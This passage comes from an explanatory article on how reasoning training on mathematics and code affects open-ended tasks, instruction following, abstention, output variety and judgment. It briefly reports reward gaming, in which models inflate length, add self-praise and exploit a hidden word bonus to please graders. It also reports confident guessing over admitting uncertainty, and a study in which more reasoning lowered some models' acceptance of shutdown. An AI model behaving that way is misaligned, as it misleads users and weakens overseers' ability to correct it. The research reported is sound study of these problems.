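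Someone who shares Amodei's optimism could argue that the smaller experiments prove little about frontier models. Yin and colleagues trained a 4B model for only 60 rounds of updates, and broad habits of judgment might appear only after far more practice on far more kinds of task. General-Reasoner's scores are evidence against the simplest version of this argument, but they don't rule it out.

### Better answers, or agreement with the grader

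Reward models and judge models give higher scores to many of the same features. If both score long, orderly and confident answers highly, then training with one will raise scores from the other whether or not the advice has improved. Part of the advantage of chat training could come from this overlap in scoring.

Reasoning seems to help a model find what its grader rewards, even when the reward is arbitrary. After Bhaskar and colleagues' RL, the reasoning model's replies were about 170 words longer. The share that contained self-praise, such as "Here is a comprehensive response", rose by 22 percentage points, and the share that ended with an offer to do more rose by 23. In another run, the researchers added a hidden bonus for the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, the word appeared in 96% of the reasoning model's replies and 19% of the other model's. By step 100, it appeared in about 95%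 of both models' replies.

Yin and colleagues checked their result in two ways. Controlling for length and formatting reduced chat training's lead over mathematics training on Arena-Hard only slightly, from 15.2 points to 14.2. Changing the judge had a larger effect.

| | AlpacaEval, Qwen2 judge | AlpacaEval, Gemini judge | Arena-Hard, Qwen2 judge | Arena-Hard, Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
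| Mathematics, verifier | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

Chat training stayed ahead with Gemini as the second judge, so the result doesn't depend on one judge's peculiarities. But its lead in points fell by more than half on AlpacaEval and by about half on Arena-Hard, partly because Gemini is a harsher judge. Measured in odds of winning, its advantage fell modestly on AlpacaEval, from 3.7 times to 2.9 times, and substantially on Arena-Hard, from 2.1 times to 1.4 times. A second judge can't settle the matter if all judge models favor the same kinds of answers.

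Jiang and colleagues' training avoids part of the problem because it used no reward model. A weaker version of the problem remains, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers and a closely related model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged at least one of the tests.

Human readers offer the best check on judge models' ratings. In a blind ranking of answers to 50 WildBench requests, they preferred Bhaskar and colleagues' reasoning model to its direct-reply counterpart 62% of the time. This is mild support, since a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight if readers had no preference. Readers' preference for Motwani and colleagues' stories is based on many more comparisons. It is also close to the 69% win rate for the same method on another set of writing prompts judged by GPT-5.2, so human and model ratings both indicate that the training helped, at least in fiction.

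Neither human comparison included a model trained on mathematics with a verifier. People have confirmed that training on open-ended work can improve a model's performance on such work, but the estimates of how far mathematics training falls short still come from judge models.

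## What gets worse after reasoning training

A mathematics verifier checks only the final answer, so the model gets the same reward even if it ignored the user's instructions, guessed the answer, or repeated an old solution instead of finding a new one. Researchers have measured losses in all three areas. Reinforcement learning (RL) can cause these losses too, so they are not just the forgetting that often follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

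### Following instructions

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF, a test made from 420 mathematics problems. Each problem has one to three extra instructions, such as to use no commas or to answer only in Chinese, and a program checks whether the model followed them. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics in several ways.

| Training | Obeyed every instruction (%) | Mathematics average |
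|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT on long solutions | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| RL only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| RL only, with a format reward | 14.5 | 24.8 |

The untrained model followed every instruction on 67 of the 420 problems, and the RL model did so on 44. That drop is probably too large to be chance, but the model was already bad at following them all before the training. A smaller 1.5B model fell only from 42 problems to 40.

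The format reward was a small bonus for putting the working between special markers, apart from the answer. It undid most of the loss, even though it had nothing to do with obeying the user. A model that runs its working and answer together can easily break a rule about commas, so part of the loss may come from layout. The bonus lowered the mathematics score by 3.6 points, and it didn't help two models that already specialized in mathematics.

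Other remedies also had drawbacks. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the model followed all of them 59% of the time, up from 44%, but its accuracy fell from 70% to 64%. Limiting a small distilled model to 1,000 tokens during RL made it slightly better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics.

The researchers conclude that reasoning and instruction-following trade off against each other. Their results don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, because none of these remedies rewarded following instructions. Training could do so, since a program can check a response for commas as easily as it can check an answer. Released models also differ too much for reasoning training alone to explain their scores. Qwen3-14B, whose developer also trained it for conversation, followed every instruction 51% of the time, compared with 15%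 for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was trained with RL directly from a base model. In Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment, RL on mathematics left the score on IFEval, a general test of following instructions, almost unchanged.

A better training recipe can therefore probably remove much of this loss for instructions that a program can check. It's harder to see how a verifier would help with a request such as "don't make my sister sound guilty". Open models also often fail to follow instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions such as which language to reason in or how long to reason, and even the best model's reasoning complied less than 25% of the time.

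### Answering questions that have no answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, gave a model trained with RL on mathematics a puzzle with a necessary condition removed. In the original puzzle, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one of them. The rest average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7, from a list that ran up to 69. The model's version left out "starting from 1". Without those words, the puzzle has no single answer, because 37 also works if the numbers ran from 27 to 44. The model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

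Researchers trained four models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and to 8% afterward. All four models gave it less often after training, on factual questions as well as mathematics.

The same thing happens on a wider range of questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some that have false premises or leave out a necessary detail. A good reply might say what is missing. If a tenant asks how much notice she must give without describing her lease, a lawyer would ask to see it. Two models trained on long written solutions abstained from answering 24% less often, on average, than the conversational models they were built from. They did worse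 even on questions about mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained in.

Those two models learned by SFT, so they can't show what RL does. Kirichenko and colleagues tested that with the *Tulu 3* models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The earlier stages mostly made the model better at declining to answer, except when a question lacked context. The RLVR stage then made it worse at declining.

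The models often seem to detect the problem. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but don't report this to the user. If so, the training has mostly made models less likely to admit the problem, which should be easier to fix than a missing ability. Describing in the prompt when not to answer made both reasoning and ordinary models decline to answer more often, with little increase in needless refusals.

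### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting a question right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing is better even at 1% confidence. A large enough penalty for wrong answers would make "I don't know" the better choice when confidence is low.

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Reward for "I don't know" | Average reward for guessing at 20% confidence |
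|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |

In general, if a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ and the model is right with probability $p$, a guess earns $p - (1-p)\lambda$ on average. Guessing then pays only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50% confidence, and a penalty of 4 puts it at 80%.

The penalty works only if the model sometimes says "I don't know" during training. Suppose a group of five attempts under DeepSeek's method has one right answer, three wrong ones and one "I don't know".

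| Attempt | Advantage without a penalty | Advantage with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.00 | +1.75 |
| Wrong (each of three) | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| "I don't know" | −0.50 | +0.50 |

Without the penalty for wrong answers, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer, whereas with the penalty it encourages saying so. But if the model had guessed all five times and been right once, the penalty would have no effect, because the advantages would be +2.00 for the right answer and −0.50 for each wrong one under either rule.

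OpenAI (2025) published figures in its April system card for o3 and o4-mini that look like the result of rewarding guesses. The figures come from PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Hallucinated (%) | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| Neither (%) | 37 | 8 | 16 |

The last row is the remainder, assuming both rates are shares of all the questions. Compared with the older o1, o3 gave 12 more right answers per hundred questions and 17 more wrong ones. o3 scores higher if only right answers count, but o1 scores higher, 31 to 26, if each wrong answer subtracts a point. On SimpleQA, a broader test of facts, o3's accuracy was two points higher than o1's and its hallucination rate was seven points higher.

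OpenAI said that o3 tends to make more claims overall, that smaller models such as o4-mini know less about the world, and that the cause needed more research. All three are reasoning models and differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RL on mathematics. OpenAI has since retired o3 and o4-mini, and these rates may not describe its current models.

### Rewarding doubt

Song and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't need a penalty. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

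| Test | Ordinary RL | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, refused (%) | 8 | 85 |
| Unanswerable factual questions, refused (%) | 9 | 99 |
| Grade-school mathematics, correct (%) | 90 | 85 |
| MATH500, correct (%) | 72 | 72 |
| AMC 2023 competition, correct (%) | 57 | 50 |

The model was trained to refuse using only mathematics questions, yet it refused almost every unanswerable factual question. This may not be transfer from mathematics, because the factual test contained no answerable questions. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. The mathematics scores rule out such blanket refusal only for mathematics questions.

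Some of the lost accuracy may be avoidable. Another language model made the unanswerable problems by altering ordinary ones, and two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% did not meet the standard. If some of those were still solvable, the training rewarded the model for giving up on them. The right proportion of unanswerable problems also depends on the model. A 1.5B mathematics model hardly changed when they made up 10% of its training problems, and needed 30%.

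This remedy teaches a model to recognize defective questions, but refusing a sound question because it was too hard still earned no reward. The model therefore does best to refuse only when the question is more likely to be defective than the model's answer is to be right. If it has a 20% chance of solving a problem and there is a 10% chance that the problem is defective, it should still guess.

Trainers could also have the model state its confidence, grade that confidence as a forecast with the Brier score, and subtract the score from the reward. A model that is right 20% of the time and says so would lose 0.16 on average. If it claimed to be 90% sure, it would lose 0.65. The model earns the most by reporting its actual confidence, whether high or low, and the user still gets an answer, along with an indication of how far to trust it.

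However the reward is set, a model that declines to answer when unsure will lose some right answers. If it declines every question on which it is 20% confident, it gives up one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoids. That is usually worthwhile in medicine, but not in an exam that doesn't penalize mistakes. Caution is harder to train on judgment tasks, because a trainer can't penalize a wrong answer or score a stated confidence without knowing what was right. Except in forecasting, a model would have to learn caution on checkable problems and apply it to judgment tasks.

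### Fewer ways to be right

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, studied problems that have several correct solutions, such as coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Their measure of variety is the chance that two correct answers from the same model use different solutions:

$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

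Here $q_c$ is the share of the model's correct answers that use solution $c$. A model that uses six solutions equally often scores 0.83. A model that uses one solution 95% of the time and another 5% of the time scores about 0.10.

Qwen2.5-3B's output was less varied after RLVR training in 14 of 15 comparisons. The model could solve 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way before training, but 22 after one version of the training.

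Real training can drift away from Shenfeld and colleagues' ideal case, in which correct methods keep their original proportions. For example, if a model solves a quadratic equation correctly by factoring 60% of the time and by using the formula 20% of the time, then 16 attempts will produce about ten correct solutions by factoring and three by the formula. Each correct solution earns the same reward, but factoring is rewarded about three times as often, which makes it more common in the next round. If the model stops using the formula, training can no longer reinforce it.

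d'Aliberti and colleagues fixed this by saving one example of each correct solution the model found and having it practise all of them equally often. Both accuracy and variety improved, in three sizes of model and on all five kinds of problem. The narrowing is therefore not a price that a model has to pay for accuracy.

Part of the loss in the range of problems a model can solve comes from training for too long. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7B mathematics model for 20 passes through its problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its accuracy on the first try rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A model that solves a problem in one of eight tries will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more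 practice on that problem can't extend its range. Training only on problems the model had failed all eight times raised the 256-try score above the base model's on difficult tests.

During ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. RL may therefore add new abilities, rather than only elicit existing ones, even when the total number of problems the model can solve falls.

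Reasoning training also makes a model's answers less varied on problems it hasn't practised. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained a 7B base model on mathematics and sampled 32 answers to each problem at several points during training. The answers became steadily more alike in wording, logic and meaning. The researchers also counted short algebraic or logical phrases that recurred in at least half of the answers to a problem. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on practised problems and from 840 to 3,476 on new ones.

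Frontier models from 2026 produce very little variety in their solutions to these tasks. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models answered 99% of the problems correctly but scored only 0.23 for variety, compared with 0.57 for a model with under 2 billion parameters that answered 27% correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 1,024 of its attempts at a set of coloring problems right, but eight attempts at the same problem produced only 1.16 different colorings on average. Even hundreds of attempts didn't produce all the valid colorings. Without copies of these models from before their RL, we can't tell from these scores which stage of training was responsible.

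### Stories and ideas

A writer who asks for ten plots wants them to differ, whereas one correct solution to a problem is usually enough. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of outputs from three versions of Olmo 3, an open 7B model, on 15 tasks that included stories and summaries. The "Think" version was first trained on 2.3 million long solutions written by two stronger models, and "Instruct" on a broader mixture. Both then went through preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, followed by RL. The third version, "RL-Zero", received only RL, applied directly to the base model.

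| Share of the base model's variety remaining (%) | After SFT | After preference training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93 |

Imitating two models' reasoning caused the largest share of the lost variety, and RL caused little of it. Broader data helped Instruct, which started as a copy of Think taken after SFT, regain some of that variety. Turning off Think's written reasoning did not restore it.

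Think and Instruct wrote stories with 63% less variety than the base model's, but a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories kept almost all of the variety, and the judge preferred them only about half the time. RL on mathematics, code and other prompts, with no reward for fiction, seems to have made the stories neither more repetitive nor better.

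Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, found a similar pattern when a larger OLMo model continued stories from *The New Yorker*. Before any further training, the model's style varied six times as much from story to story as the human writers' did. That ratio fell to 0.84 after SFT and 0.49 after preference training, and was 0.52 after RLVR. The share of sentences expressing conflict fell from 47% in the base model to 7.5% in the final one, compared with about 20% in the human originals. RLVR came last, when there was less variety left to lose, but RL-Zero's results suggest that the order doesn't fully explain why variety didn't fall further during RLVR.

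The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models' ideas less varied. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compared research ideas from four 2026 models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, three of the four produced ideas that were better but more alike. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found no consistent link between reasoning training and variety in marketing ideas.

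Some loss of variety is unavoidable, because wrong answers differ from each other and a more accurate model gives fewer of them. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on IFEval but only 38% on a set of programming problems. The rest came from the model making fewer mistakes. Fiction has no answer key to separate mistakes from unusual choices, so a trainer who wants better stories without losing the unusual ones has to judge which of those are good.

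## Experiments that vary how long one model thinks

Many recent models can answer immediately or write out their reasoning first, and users can often set a thinking budget, which limits how much reasoning the model writes. This lets researchers ask one model the same questions with thinking off, with thinking on, or at several budgets. The model's size, training data and training method stay the same, so they can't explain differences between the answers.

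These experiments measure the effect of using written reasoning, not the effect of training on mathematics, because a model keeps its training when someone turns its thinking off. Suppose mathematics training raised a model's score on legal questions from 50 to 60, both with thinking on and with it off. The two scores would still be equal, so the experiment would miss the whole gain. A difference between the modes could also come from other training. Bhaskar and colleagues' models, for example, learned to write useful plans by practising on chat.

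The results still matter for transfer. If extra reasoning doesn't improve a model's answers to judgment tasks, a habit of reasoning for longer, learned from training on mathematics and code, probably doesn't help much with those tasks.

The settings also don't always isolate the effect of thinking. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) documents that models sometimes keep reasoning after a user tells them not to. *HireWatch* (2026) tests whether models comply with American employment law. In that test, turning on Claude Sonnet 4.6's thinking also meant raising its temperature, which controls how random its choices are, from 0 to 1, so either change could have affected its answers.

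### Written reasoning before reasoning models

Users could get earlier models to reason in writing by adding a request such as "think step by step", a method called chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step and direct answers from 110 papers. Reasoning step by step raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only 0.7 points, from 56.1 to 56.8.

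The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the total gain from written reasoning came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's answer. Written reasoning helped mainly with carrying out calculations.

There were exceptions. One of the ten largest gains outside mathematics and logic was on a set of legal-argument questions, although Sprague and colleagues point out that these questions also require a lot of reasoning. A judge model scored only slightly higher on a test of free-form answers when it planned first.

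This research appeared in September 2024, the month OpenAI announced o1, and none of the 14 models had been trained to reason at length, as o1 had. Such training can change the result. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, planning before a reply helped far more after reinforcement learning on chat had rewarded the replies that followed the plans.

Some tasks still benefit little from longer thinking. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tests 14 reasoning models on factual questions. At higher effort, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning with almost no change in accuracy, and GPT-5 mini hallucinated more.

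### Following instructions

Instructions such as "use no commas" take little reasoning to understand, so they are a good test of reasoning's side effects. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step before answering. Thirteen of 14 models got worse on IFEval, which tests instructions of this kind, and all 14 got worse on ComplexBench, which combines instructions that depend on each other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2 to 59.0 on IFEval, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6 to 90.2 with its built-in thinking mode on.

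Li and colleagues read the answers and found that reasoning helped models produce valid formats and meet odd requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt performance when a model planned its content but neglected a word limit, or added a seemingly useful English explanation to an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) found a similar split by switching thinking on and off in five Qwen3 models. Thinking lowered their IFEval scores by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of the prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. The table gives the effect of thinking in percentage points.

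| Kind of instruction | All answers | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of an answer | +5.3 | +4.5 |
| Precision, such as exact punctuation | −8.5 | −1.6 |
| Other | +0.6 | 0.0 |

The last column includes only pairs of answers whose word counts were within 30% of each other. Most of the loss in precision disappears in these pairs, which suggests that longer answers caused much of it by giving the model more chances to make mistakes. Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the groups may have been chosen to fit them. But the planning group also improved and the precision group also got worse in all four models from another family, Tencent's Hunyuan.

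The study also helps explain why Qwen3-14B's IFEval score fell by more than half in Huan and colleagues' tests when the model wrote out its working. Senthil Kumar removed the working before grading the answer, and the same model's score fell only from 76.5 to 76.0. Almost all of the earlier drop therefore probably came from grading the working along with the answer.

### Questions that get harder with more thinking

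In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, a pattern called inverse scaling. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on counting objects amid irrelevant details, predicting students' grades, solving logic puzzles and answering questions related to AI safety.

One counting question describes a room of $n$ people in which there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday. It then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, since the question mentions only one room. But a model may recognize the famous Birthday Paradox and start looking for $n$:

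$$1 - \frac{365}{365} \times \frac{364}{365} \times \cdots \times \frac{343}{365} \approx 0.507$$

The product has 23 factors, so it is correct to calculate that there are 23 people, but the question wasn't about the number of people. Opus 4 and R1 got less accurate on such questions as their reasoning budgets grew. o3 did better when the researchers inserted more irrelevant puzzles, apparently because these made the birthday paradox harder to recognize. Practice on well-known problems could plausibly cause this mistake, though the experiment didn't vary the training.

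Simpler distractions also made the model less accurate when it reasoned for longer. When a prompt mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities and asked how many fruits there were, Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy on such questions dropped to between 85% and 90%.

Predicting grades is the closest of these tasks to judgment. The models received details about a student, such as study hours, sleep and stress, and predicted a grade from 0 to 10. Study hours were the best predictor, correlating 0.73 with actual grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. It is easy to argue convincingly that a tired student will do badly, even if tiredness hardly affects grades in this data. Giving the model examples of other students with their real grades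 largely corrected the problem. The effect varied by model, and Qwen3-32B's predictions improved with more reasoning.

In their longest attempts at the logic puzzles, the models often tried every possible arrangement and kept doubting sound deductions. On questions about being shut down, the share of answers that accepted shutdown changed with more reasoning, falling from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rising from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

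Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and they saw no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so their results show that more reasoning can hurt but not how often it does. Some of the steepest declines also come from a weaker comparison, in which they set no budget, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. This comparison is weaker because a model may write more because it is already confused, in which case stopping it earlier wouldn't help. With five distractions in the prompt, R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest, but it did not fall this way when the researchers set the budget.

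### Tasks on which deliberation hurts people

People do some tasks worse when they put their thoughts into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks on which psychologists had found this effect. They predicted that models would also show it on three of them, where the cause seemed to be the limits of language or a preference for simple rules. They didn't expect it on the other three, where the cause was particular to people, such as a small working memory. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

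| Task | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize strings that follow hidden rules | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Match two pictures of the same face | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Notice that two statements conflict | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judge how much water to put in a cup | 38% | 40% |
| Choose the best of four apartments | 80% | 87% |

The vehicle task shows how reasoning can hurt performance. A general rule based on one feature predicted the right label 80% of the time, and each vehicle also had a unique color. GPT-4o soon learned all ten labels from the feedback when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it seemed to keep relying on the rule and stayed at about eight correct labels out of ten.

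The models did not follow the human pattern on the last three tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy on the conflicting statements was close to chance, so it had much more room to rise than to fall. The difference on the water task was too small to matter. In the original apartment experiment, people saw 48 facts for one second each and chose worse after deliberating, whereas the models had all the facts available to them.

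Choosing an apartment is the task closest to judgment, but Liu and colleagues scored it by having GPT-4o rate every feature and counting the apartment with the highest average as the right answer. Reasoning may have helped the model add up the features rather than decide what matters to a tenant. The figures in the table are also for cases with a clear winner. When the apartments were close, GPT-4o scored 47% without reasoning and 45% with it.

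Other models didn't always follow the predictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the hidden-rules task when it reasoned. The study's largest reported drop, 36.3 points, comes from comparing OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4o, so other differences between the two models may explain part of it.

Matching faces is hard to do in words, and current models have a similar problem with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Google DeepMind's Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter score that requires them to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions.

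Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbolic tasks. If a model misreads a picture, reasoning about its own description probably won't reveal the mistake. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had answered wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general.

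The effect of longer thinking varies even among commonsense questions in text. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped on questions about social intent but hurt on those involving trick wording or simple physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer thinking to failure at tracking what other people believe.

### Grading and moral choices

Grading someone else's work is closer to judgment, although researchers usually test it on answers whose quality they already know. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, had three small Qwen3 models choose the better of two answers, with and without thinking. Thinking improved their choices most in mathematics and coding. It helped little with safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes made the choices worse.

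Zhang and colleagues' results support the claim that reasoning helps a judge check work in subjects where it has practised solving problems. The researchers conclude more broadly that skills learned from solving problems transfer to judging, but their results don't show that this extends to judging an apology or a negotiating strategy.

Extra reasoning doesn't always help, even in mathematics. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference grades on 84% of proofs whether it used about 2,400 tokens of reasoning or 10,400. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% at its lowest reasoning setting to 84% at its highest. In another grading task, in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judge models were 96.5% accurate at their default effort and 96.4% at low effort. On the ambiguous cases, they scored 64.2%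 at default effort and 64.5% at low effort.

More effort can also bias a model's judgment. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested models on grading the work of AI agents that operate computers. At its highest effort, GPT-5.6 Sol came close to human graders at recognizing which goals an agent had pursued and completed. But higher effort made it worse at judging whether a goal was feasible, because it became too optimistic.

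Moral questions often have no agreed answer to grade against. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five frontier models on 100 scenarios, from classic trolley problems to predictive policing. Light thinking changed 1% to 9% of a model's verdicts. It more often changed the ethical theory the model named as its reason, in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

Across all the scenarios, light thinking hardly changed how often the models agreed. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed when not thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, but Madur chose those scenarios because the models disagreed, so some would have moved toward agreement by chance. Light thinking averaged 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so Claude's verdicts may have been stable because it reasoned so little.

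The subject of the reasoning may matter more than its length. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models that judged an act to be wrong but sometimes chose it anyway. Asking a model to think about what was at stake brought its choices closer to its own judgment than a non-moral task of the same length did. In Llama 3.1, the tendency to choose the wrong act after moral reasoning was about 30% of what it was after the non-moral task. In OLMo 3 it was about 72%, though a token limit cut off most of that model's reasoning. The experiment shows that reasoning can make a model act more consistently with its moral views, but not that it improves those views.

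### Why longer reasoning sometimes fails

Errors may compound over a long argument. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never catches a mistake, a 50-step argument has about a 61% chance of being entirely right, and a 200-step argument about 13%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes Wu and colleagues' theory of compounding errors, in which accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and more capable models do best with shorter reasoning.

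A model that checks its work should avoid some of this problem. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found little sign that Qwen3 models' gains from thinking came from recovering from mistakes partway through a response. The share of responses that looked likely to succeed from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61% with thinking. This isn't conclusive, because a model that reliably corrects its later mistakes would also look likely to succeed from the start.

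Another explanation is that the instruction has less influence on the answer after the model has reasoned. A model's attention weights determine how strongly each earlier word influences the next word it writes. Li and colleagues measured the attention that models paid to the words of an instruction while writing their answers. It was usually lower after reasoning, and it dropped further in cases where reasoning had made the answer worse. Fu and colleagues improved instruction-following by repeating the instructions after the reasoning, which fits this explanation. However, Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and how well models followed instructions. We would expect one if the instruction's influence weakened as the text grew longer.

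The third possibility is that longer reasoning makes answers more varied. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested small distilled models on mathematics, adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop reasoning. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000.

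They explain the rise and fall by treating answers as points on a line. If the model's average answer is a distance $d$ from the best one, its answers have spread $\sigma$, and the reward has width $\sigma_r$, then the average reward is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2)}} \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2)}\right)$$

With $d = 3$ and $\sigma_r = 1$, the average reward is 0.010 when the spread is 0.5, 0.080 when it is 3, and 0.046 when it is 8. When a model's usual answer is wrong, some variety raises the average reward because a few answers land near the right one, but too much variety spreads the answers so widely that fewer do. By this account, early gains from longer reasoning don't show that the model is reasoning better.

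Forcing a model to continue after it has tried to stop is unusual, though, and the results differ under ordinary reasoning budgets. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separated consistent mistakes, such as always picking the same wrong option, from mistakes that changed between attempts. Among answers to the same questions, errors were less consistent in the longer ones, but accuracy was similar. Giving the models larger budgets made their errors slightly more consistent. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign of uncertainty more often than a cause of it.

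Greater variety also can't explain why Opus 4 shifted weight toward sleep and stress when predicting grades, because that shift was in one direction. The three explanations probably apply to different tasks.

When a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, taking a majority vote over several independent attempts can work better than one long attempt. Ghosal and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 20% for the same number of tokens. Voting can pick an answer to a multiple-choice diagnosis, but ten legal memos will all be different, so someone still has to judge which is best.

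## Why gains in released models are hard to credit to mathematics and code

When a company releases a reasoning model that writes better legal memos than its predecessor, the improvement is hard to credit to training in mathematics and code because the two models usually differ in many other ways. The new model may have had extra training in writing, been pretrained on different text, or been trained on some of the test questions. Reasoning training may also have raised its scores without improving its reasoning.

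### What else went into DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is unusually easy to examine because DeepSeek published scores for the versions it made along the way. R1-Zero, described earlier, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning (RL). R1 took a longer route:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked solutions, rewritten to sound like a person thinking aloud. This version is called Dev1.
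2. RL on reasoning problems, with a small bonus for keeping to one language, produced Dev2.
3. DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were correct solutions to reasoning problems, and the other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. The result was Dev3.
4. A final 1,700 steps of RL produced R1. The last 400 steps added general requests, with reward models scoring the replies.

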